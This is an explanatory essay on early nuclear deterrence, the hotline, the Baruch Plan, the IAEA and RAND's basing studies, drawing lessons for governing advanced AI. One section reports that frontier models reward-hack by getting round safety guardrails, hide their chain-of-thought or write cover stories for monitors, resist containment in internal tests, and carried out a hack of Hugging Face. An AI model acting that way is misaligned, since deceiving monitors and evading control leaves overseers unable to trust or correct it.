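# What nuclear deterrence, the hotline and early arms control can teach about governing advanced AI

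## What problem did nuclear weapons pose in 1945–1965, and why is AI compared with it?

A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The United States built the first in 1945. Over the next twenty years the Soviet Union built its own, both countries moved from atomic bombs to far more powerful hydrogen bombs and from aircraft to missiles, and each became able to destroy the other's cities. The two governments disagreed over Berlin, the future of Germany and much else. Each had to avoid nuclear war with a rival it could neither trust nor disarm without unacceptable losses. Their efforts to do so produced a theory of deterrence, an emergency hotline between the two capitals and a first treaty restricting nuclear tests. Since at least 2015, researchers have looked to this history for guidance on artificial intelligence (AI).

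### The years 1945 to 1965

- July and August 1945. The United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, then dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. It is still the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The United States’ Nuclear Inventory* (2020).
- 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American aircraft picked up the radioactivity, and on 23 September Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, told the public. The American monopoly had lasted four years.
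- 1 November 1952. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb sets off the fusion of light atoms. Vaynman and Williams (2005), in *Nuclear Numbers, Then and Now*, put the power of such weapons at roughly a thousand times that of the earlier kind and credit both countries with them by 1953. On a stricter definition the Soviet Union got there in November 1955.
- 4 October 1957. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The rocket was a version of an intercontinental missile, so a warhead could reach the United States by the same means, in about half an hour.
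- October 1962. The Cuban missile crisis, a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, brought the two countries close to nuclear war.
- 20 June 1963. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). It created the Moscow–Washington hotline, a standing link reserved for emergencies. The aim, in the summary of Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, was to lower the risk of a nuclear exchange through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack.
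- 5 August 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests alone. Negotiations had taken more than eight years, by the reckoning of the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The arsenals grew throughout this period. The American totals for 1962 and 1965 below are official figures from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), a fact sheet by NNSA, the US agency in charge of warheads. The Soviet totals are outside estimates. The 1962 estimate comes from *Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Kristensen and Norris, two analysts who count nuclear arsenals.

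| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US warheads for each Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | about 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | about 12 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | about 3,350 | about 8 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | about 5 |

These totals overstate what either side could have fired at short notice. Most of the American warheads were battlefield weapons. Kristensen and Norris estimate that at the height of the Cuban crisis, the United States had about 3,500 weapons ready for use and the Soviet Union had perhaps 300 to 500.

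Missiles also left governments much less time to think. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes how shorter warning times led the United States to keep armed bombers in the air around the clock. Later, the country kept about a third of its strategic bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, before incoming warheads could destroy their bases.

President Kennedy concluded that an American lead of eight to one, or even five to one, was not decisive. According to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, Kennedy had seen the briefings on American war plans by the time of the test ban and realised that striking the Soviet Union first could not meaningfully limit the damage it would do in return. Most of the vocabulary of the period was developed to explain why this was so and what to do about it.

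### Deterrence and arms control in plain words

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an opponent that it would lose more than it would gain by acting. Defence, by contrast, stops an attack or reduces the damage. A government that relies on deterrence leaves its opponent able to attack and tries to ensure that the opponent will not want to.

Whether the threat works depends on what would survive an attack. A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the opponent by destroying its missiles and bombers before it can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after such an attack. The surviving force need not be large, since each warhead may destroy a city, so a side with far fewer weapons can still deter the other. Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Two governments may both prefer peace, but if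 their bombers sit exposed on a few airfields, each has some reason in a crisis to strike before the other does, and each knows that the other has it too.

The definition of deterrence doesn't specify how many weapons it requires. Norris thinks that the American numbers were arbitrary, whatever officials told Congress, and that the idea of deterrence could be used to justify anything anyone wanted to buy. General James Gavin testified in 1956 and 1957 that the Army alone needed 151,000 warheads. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles; the United States bought 2,433 over the life of the programme.

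Arms control is cooperation between rivals to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It does not always reduce weapons. The 1963 treaty did not reduce the American stockpile, which by NNSA's figures rose from 28,133 warheads just before the signing to a peak of 31,255 in 1967. Thomas Schelling, the best-known theorist of arms control, thought its basic aim was strategic stability. Cameron argues that this does not explain the actual negotiations, and that American leaders used arms control more broadly, as one tool for containing disputes that could have led to war, starting with the one over Germany.

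Some agreements reduce misunderstanding between rivals without restricting what they may build. These steps, which are usually voluntary, are called confidence-building measures. Examples include the hotline and advance notice of certain military activities. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange such notices. These centres are separate from the hotline, which the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes as reserved for heads of government.

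When an agreement sets limits, each party wants to verify that the others are keeping to them. Verification was the sticking point in the test ban talks, because inspectors checking for underground nuclear tests could also see other things. According to the JFK Library, the Soviet government feared that inspections on its soil would turn into spying and expose how greatly it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver.

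### AI in December 2026

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their successors. "General-purpose" separates them from, say, a chess program: the same system can write software, work on a proof and draft a letter. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, generally refers to AI with human-level cognitive abilities, as Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, explains. Superintelligence lies further on. It is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, which is a much looser use.)

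By December 2026 the best AI systems were doing outstanding original work in some fields, though they were not superintelligent. Mills's Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous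 and outsiders cannot inspect the tests, so it is hard to tell how many colleagues share their view. Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

These employees fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. If operators notice a misbehaving program and switch it off, they have not lost control. Mills describes how training can lead a model to misbehave and why its operators might fail to catch it. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. As models become more capable, they also get better at earning rewards in unintended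 ways, such as getting round a safety guardrail when cheating leads to a higher score. To catch this, developers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. But according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning entirely or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them.

### What prompts the comparison

Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, found 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. People outside academia make similar comparisons, with public proposals for an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a government effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Scholars dispute whether nuclear history is a good guide to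 AI, but the reasons people turn to it are fairly clear.

One reason AI is compared with nuclear weapons is that the same knowledge can bring great benefit and great danger. Nuclear fission is used in power stations and in bombs that can destroy cities. Mills describes recent advances in AI reasoning that came in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research at the same time. Unreleased models produced the proofs, and unreleased models were also responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

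The timing also seems similar. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and knew for the next seven years that a bomb was possible in theory, though no one had built one. Leó Szilárd, among the first to see the danger, urged colleagues to keep their results secret and tried to alert policymakers. Several of the works that Hatz reviews study this period because AI researchers may now be in a similar one, expecting much more powerful systems and arguing about what to do before they arrive.

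Another parallel is the rivalry between two leading powers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built about 97 per cent of the roughly 125,000 warheads produced since 1945. Britain, France and China all had the bomb by 1965, but fewer than 500 warheads among them. In discussions of AI, the two rivals are the United States and China. Hatz notes that scholars mostly avoid calling this competition an arms race, because AI has uses across the whole economy and is not a particular weapon. The term "technology race" is more common.

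Rivals fear falling behind. According to Norris, one of the main causes of the nuclear build-up was the belief that America could find security in technical superiority. The Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, and each Soviet success gave Americans a reason for the next step. Chester Barnard, a business executive who had advised the US government on atomic energy, called this belief in technical superiority "a most deadly illusion" as early as 1950.

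The worry with AI is that developers who expect a rival to overtake them will deploy systems before they understand them. Hatz cites a mathematical model of such a race, by Stafford and colleagues (2022), in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the model, investment in safety can also increase the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Some of the pressure is domestic. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and Norris names rivalry between the American armed services, each of which wanted its own nuclear weapons, as another main cause of the nuclear build-up.

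Finally, in both cases the harm crosses borders. In 1959 fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and wheat from the northern American states, and opposition to testing grew as people learned of the danger. According to the JFK Library's summary, the 1963 treaty let a country keep testing underground only if no radioactive debris fell outside its own territory. An AI model that can break into computers can in principle reach any machine on the internet, whichever country its developer is in, and a government that regulates only its own companies has no control over a model that somebody trains and runs abroad.

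## Why did the plan for an international atomic authority fail, and what would an AI authority need?

In 1946 the United States proposed to put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under one international authority. The plan failed within the year. A smaller agency followed in 1957, then a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. People who propose international bodies for AI borrow from all three.

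### An authority that would own the mines

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy. The American government had no detailed plan to present to it, so the State Department asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal chaired the group and ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. The other members included Chester Barnard, the president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted much of the text. After seven weeks they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee supervised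 the work.

The consultants set out to design an inspection system but gave up on it. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, they wrote that the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" while nations kept atomic energy in their own hands. Power stations and bombs need the same uranium and much of the same industry, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with material it was allowed to have. The consultants also thought that national rivalry was the fatal defect of inspection schemes, and that arguments over which uses were acceptable would wreck any agreement (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*).

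They proposed an Atomic Development Authority instead. It would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, refine the ore and run every plant that made material fit for a bomb, including the American factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would also do the research on atomic explosives, so that no country could surprise it. Nations would keep the safer activities, such as running power stations on fuel from the Authority. Violations would be much easier to recognise, because any government that mined uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

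The consultants also planned for the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no single nation would hold most of them if the system broke down.

The plan's technical weakness was its reliance on "denatured" fuel, which would contain an added isotope that made it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period written with AI in mind, calls this a gamble on a speculative fix that never worked out. The consultants admitted that a country with enough engineering skill could remove the added isotope.

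Barnard and colleagues were also vague about American bombs. The United States would have to stop making them at some stage, but they set no date and did not say whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or go to the UN. The United States would also share its knowledge in stages, with bomb design last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. Barnard and colleagues argued that the sacrifice was smaller than it looked, because the American monopoly would end anyway and their plan would only bring the date forward.

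### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch opened his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 by saying that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). By then he had changed the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode, the original relied on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to prevent the permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing it.

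Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. The table compares the three proposals, mainly following Zaidi and Dafoe.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns and runs them, including mines | The Authority owns or manages them, but private firms keep mining and refining | National governments keep them |
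| American bombs | The US stops production at an unspecified stage | The US gives them up once controls and penalties are in place | Every country destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| First step | The US shares the information needed for negotiations | The Soviet Union submits to a survey of its resources | All parties promise not to make or use bombs |
| Violations | Other countries get early warning | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law, and the veto stays |

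Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so Gromyko's terms were unacceptable in Washington. Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected the Americans to agree. It wanted the propaganda and perhaps some information about the American programme. By the middle of 1946 Truman's administration was also negotiating mainly for show.

At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. No plan could work without the Soviet Union, so everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. The following year the Soviet government proposed a scheme with inspections, but the majority held that inspection was not enough without international ownership. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

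### Why the negotiations failed

The plan may have failed because Stalin simply wanted a bomb. After Hiroshima he committed the country fully to building one. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the project. If Gromyko was right, no wording could have saved the plan. But he also recalled that Stalin expected Truman to keep the American bomb, which may be partly why Stalin refused. This is hard to settle because historians have far less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones.

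The order of concessions gave Stalin a good reason to refuse, whatever he wanted. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, the secrecy of its scientific progress and of its uranium supply. Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. After the survey, the Americans could have walked away with their bombs, factories and overseas bases intact. A survey of Soviet mines and laboratories would also have been useful to American war planners, who that January had picked out 17 Soviet cities as targets for atomic bombs.

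A fairer order would have been hard to design, because under any staged plan somebody takes the early risks. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a basic obstacle to arms control. They see monitoring as another, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed so much that the Soviet Union would have felt in mortal danger. According to Hatz's summary of a study for the American research institute RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. Both accounts can be right, since some early risk was unavoidable and Baruch's plan gave nearly all of it to the weaker side.

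Much of the public argument was about the veto, but the veto explains little of why the plan failed. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response would be war, and the other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Baruch had oversold the issue to the American public and so had little room to compromise.

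Secrecy did more damage, because it made the American monopoly seem likely to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules made it hard for them to argue the point. Truman believed Groves, so he had little reason to trade the monopoly away. Still, secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since anyone could read in the published report that the monopoly was bound to end.

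Domestic politics also worked against the plan. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. International control had already lost much of its support after news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. Many of the scientists who favoured it were busy with the domestic dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country couldn't keep it for long.

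Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that clearer, better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one in which the United States and the Soviet Union were equally powerful or had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. They are probably right that the plan would have failed anyway. But the United States never offered a deal that required it to give something up early, largely because of secrecy and domestic politics, so nobody can know how Stalin would have responded to one.

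### The smaller bargain that lasted

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to give up any weapons, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to surrender because the Soviet Union now had its own bombs. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency never built up a large store of nuclear fuel, because countries preferred to deal directly with suppliers such as the United States. One of its main jobs became checking that civilian material did not end up in weapons.

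The agency can inspect nuclear sites, but it cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, 13 of which have guaranteed seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. If the board thinks a country is breaking its commitments, it can refer the case to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. Any permanent member can still veto these measures, a power Baruch wanted to remove.

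The IAEA's work in Iran shows that inspectors can tell governments what a country is doing but can't make governments keep their agreements. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there in 2002. The IAEA then sent inspectors, found violations and reported Iran to the Security Council. Years of sanctions and talks produced a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive monitoring. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to cut back its compliance.

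Most of the agency's inspection work now comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* traces the treaty to a fear, shared by Washington and Moscow, that nuclear weapons would spread. The US defence secretary thought eight more countries, including Sweden and Japan, might have them by 1973. The two superpowers became tacit partners in preventing that spread, and serious negotiations began in 1965.

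Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this treaty with the Baruch Plan. According to Hatz, they argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, counts about 25 years from the first bombs to a working global framework. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against crediting the shock of Hiroshima with persuading leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

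The NPT locked in the leaders' advantage more openly than the Baruch Plan had, but by then the Soviet Union was one of the leaders. It gave up very little, and countries with much less power to refuse made most of the sacrifices. An AI agreement could probably survive some unfairness too, but it would struggle if it put the strongest rival at a disadvantage. In practice, it would have to suit both the United States and China.

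### An international monopoly on advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the 1946 idea to AI. An international body would control the essential inputs for the most powerful systems, above all advanced chips, much as the 1946 plan would have controlled uranium. Nobody could build such a system without the body. The United States and China would give up the most, since they and their companies could no longer build these systems independently. Much of the programming and data analysis could stay where it was. The 1946 argument for ownership over inspection also applies, because the body would not have to decide whether each national project was permitted.

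Emery-Xu and colleagues see two ways such a body could arise. Governments could agree to set it up, or a monopoly could grow out of economies of scale. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might pull so far ahead that even other great powers stopped trying to catch up. To China, this second route would look a lot like the Baruch Plan. A body that the rivals founded together, before either had a decisive lead, would have better prospects.

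To stop one country from capturing the monopoly, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest technical "keys", so that training a powerful system would require the consent of all the major powers. More crudely, they also suggest putting the data centres where any major power could bomb them. The consultants of 1946 proposed spreading out their plants for a similar reason. In both designs, joining is less risky because a country won't be helpless if the arrangement collapses. Neither safeguard does much for poorer countries, which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect to hesitate before trusting richer ones with so much power. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that the main lesson of the Baruch Plan is that governments hate giving up sovereignty, and recommends designing agreements to make this politically easier.

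### Clubs and benefit-sharing

Emery-Xu and colleagues' other model, "NPT+", requires much less of the few leading powers, which would keep advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. All other countries would give up developing it and get access to its benefits, for example by using the leading powers' models over the internet without holding copies. The restrictions could come before a formal bargain. The United States has already limited exports of advanced chips without waiting for the buyers' consent.

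They admit that this would divide the world into haves and have-nots. Guaranteed benefits could soften the division, but they think it is probably unavoidable. To hold together, the original NPT needed both civilian technology and the superpowers, which protected countries that complied and threatened those that didn't.

A bigger worry is that the leaders may never have enough capability to stop competing. Once a country has a secure second-strike capability, another warhead adds little, which eventually made it easier for Washington and Moscow to limit their arsenals. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If each advance still brings a large advantage, the leaders will keep taking risks to outdo one another. McNamara adds that AI is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon, so stigma alone would not contain it, though governments could track the chips used in training.

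"Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe (2024), takes its name and approach from Eisenhower. In Hatz's summary, member countries would regulate their own developers of advanced AI, share the benefits broadly, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stay outside. O'Keefe offers the benefit-sharing as an answer to the charge that the leading countries are looking after themselves. Hatz thinks any plan built on a club of advanced states still risks widening the gap between countries. A rival that can make enough of its own chips also has less reason to join, so it would need a say in the rules as well as a share of the benefits.

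### An "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA-like body for superintelligence in 2023. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also called for an international institution to govern AI. The NPT requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from this requirement. An AI body that copied this arrangement would exempt the countries building the most advanced AI from mandatory inspections.

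If the body did inspect the leaders, they would have to open their most valuable laboratories and data centres, and would all want to do so at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out elsewhere. Whether inspectors could detect cheating is a separate technical problem.

Wasil and colleagues draw two lessons relevant to fairness from the IAEA. The agency's board reserves some seats for technically advanced countries and fills others by region, and an AI body could balance power and representation similarly. The IAEA also helps its members with civilian nuclear technology, so an AI body might attract members by sharing safe applications. Both ideas would benefit weaker countries but would not reduce the leaders' advantage.

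In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) object to the nuclear model because they think it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular uses of AI. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on the Baruch Plan, Signore Galilei is more sympathetic to international control but suspects that a single monopoly is much less feasible than partial, targeted measures.

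The nuclear record supports that suspicion, since governments adopted only the partial measures. But those measures did not stop the race between the two leading nuclear powers, whose combined arsenals passed 37,000 warheads in 1965, eight years after the IAEA opened. An agency or a club on the nuclear model could help a great deal if the main danger from AI is that many countries or terrorists will get hold of it. But an agreement that leaves the leaders in AI free to race doesn't address the danger that one of them loses control of a system it is building.

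## How did RAND researchers work out what makes deterrence stable?

After the talks on international control failed, the United States and later the Soviet Union relied on deterrence. Researchers at RAND, which worked mainly for the US Air Force, came to argue that two countries could each have enough bombs to destroy the other and still have strong reasons to strike first. Many people in the 1950s thought instead that deterrence came automatically once both countries had hydrogen bombs. The RAND researchers reached their view while studying the practical question of where to base aircraft.

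### The bomber bases

RAND began studying the Air Force's bomber bases in the summer of 1951. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, led the work. The full report, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues' *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), is usually known by its number, R-266.

The main American bomber, the B-47, could hit a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and fly home without refuelling. Soviet industrial targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force had therefore planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s at home in peacetime and move them to overseas bases when a war began.

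Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four ways of basing the same bombers. For each, they worked out what it would cost to destroy the same set of Soviet targets, including tankers, defences and the bombers that would be lost in the air or on the ground. They assumed that the Soviet Union would adapt its attack and air defences to exploit the weaknesses of each plan. A base near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target, but it put the parked bombers within reach of many more Soviet aircraft.

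| Where the bombers operate from | Result |
|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Short flights, but a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the force on the ground |
| Overseas bases further back | The worst choice, with expensive long flights and bases that are still vulnerable |
| The United States, refuelling in the air | Safer bases, but a campaign costs more than three times as much as with refuelling on the ground |
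| The United States, landing briefly overseas to refuel | The most destructive power for the money, with low losses on the ground |

Overseas bases were vulnerable because they would get very little warning. Five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, and there was rarely time to get the aircraft away. But a bomber that stopped near Soviet territory just to refuel would be on the ground for only two or three hours, so an attacker would probably hit an empty base.

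Bases in the United States weren't safe either. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there. Enough warning to fly the bombers out would reduce the loss to less than 20 per cent.

The researchers also asked what would happen if they had underestimated the Soviet Union. If the United States built more bases, the Soviet Union could build more bombs, and bigger bombs could defeat shelters. Any defence that left the bombers on base during an attack worked only as long as Soviet forces stayed small. Getting the bombers away worked against a much wider range of attacks. This was a strong argument for it, because nobody in Washington knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956.

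*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) says that the Air Force decided early in the 1950s to bring many bombers home and use overseas bases chiefly for refuelling. It is hard to say how much RAND influenced this decision, because R-266 notes that the Air Force had already adopted refuelling bases for some of its bombers and was moving closer to the plan that the researchers preferred. Wohlstetter still wanted to keep the overseas bases, and called them indispensable in a later reply to a critical general, which Air & Space Forces Magazine published as *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*.

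The solution was also short-lived. In the same year as R-266, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with essentially no warning.

### Why matching weapons is not deterrence

R-266 was about getting the greatest striking power for the money. Two years later, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) focused on what would survive a Soviet attack. It argued that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence, since one atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber could destroy a great many modern jets on the ground.

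A large unprotected force could be worse than useless. If the Soviet Union could win only by striking first, it would have a very strong reason to do so. RAND recommended some fifty measures, including more radar to the south, faster evacuation and shelters for aircraft. Together they would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. One of the examples it criticized came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who imagined that the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads, each with its own missile, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that even then only an insane adventurer would attack, because ten hydrogen bombs could do such terrible damage.

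But Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter imagined the bombers at ten separate places, in shelters that would survive unless they were inside a bomb's crater. Even so, he put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million. We can reconstruct his figure from ten thousand missiles, which allow a thousand for each shelter. If each missile has only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying the shelter, the chance that all thousand fail is roughly one in a million. Any bombers already in the air would then have to get past alerted air defences.

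Survival is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter thought a retaliatory force had to clear.

| What the force must do | An example of the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents | Keeping many armed bombers in the air is expensive and makes accidents more likely |
| Survive the attack | Bombers on runway alert may escape other bombers, but not missiles fired from nearby seas |
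| Decide to retaliate and get the order through | An attacker can jam radio links to submarines and destroy command centres |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Most American bombers needed tankers, overseas bases or both |
| Get past air defences | Small missiles have little room for decoys and jammers |
| Destroy the target despite shelters | Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000, but if the people had good shelters it would take about 60 |

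A weapon could do very well at one hurdle and badly at another. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile, for example, would be hard to find and destroy, but also hard to reach with orders. Losses also compound from one hurdle to the next. If each of the last five hurdles stopped 20 per cent of the weapons that reached it, only about a third of the force would destroy its targets.

Simply spreading the force over more bases was too expensive. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, while a Soviet missile that could destroy it cost perhaps $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

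Wohlstetter also argued that nuclear war would not always look like suicide to Soviet leaders. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. In a bad enough crisis, with its allies in revolt or an American attack apparently on the way, striking first might look like the smaller risk. Deterrence therefore requires an attack to look worse than waiting, even when waiting looks very bad.

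### Striking first out of fear

A government might also attack only because it expects to be attacked. Schelling, an economist, compared this to a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, perhaps in self-defence.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two rational governments could get caught in the same trap. The paper later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

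An example with invented numbers shows how fear of an attack can lead a state to strike first. Suppose the state loses nothing if there is peace, 100 units if it is struck first, and 60 if it strikes first, because the rival can still retaliate with whatever survives. If the state waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that the rival will attack. If it strikes, it loses 60 whether or not the rival would have attacked. It therefore prefers to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely.

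Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND economist, called this threshold the "critical risk". In the version given by Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, it depends on three outcomes:

critical risk = (cost of striking first − cost of peace) ÷ (cost of being struck first − cost of peace)

The cost of striking first depends mostly on how much of the rival's force would survive.

| The rival's force | Cost of striking first | The state prefers to strike if it thinks an attack is more likely than |
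|---|---|---|
| Mostly exposed | 10 | 10% |
| Partly protected | 60 | 60% |
| Almost all protected | 95 | 95% |

Suppose that two states, A and B, both have exposed forces, and neither wants a war. Each would prefer to strike first if it thought the chance of the other attacking was above 10 per cent, but each puts that chance at 5 per cent. Then a faulty radar reading raises A's estimate to 12 per cent, and A prefers to strike. B may know nothing about the radar, but it sees A getting its bombers ready. B's own estimate passes 10 per cent, so B starts preparing too, and A takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

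When both sides have survivable forces and thresholds of 95 per cent, the same faulty reading makes no difference. A can wait and check. B knows this, so it has much less reason to fear that A will panic, and B's own preparations are less likely to alarm A.

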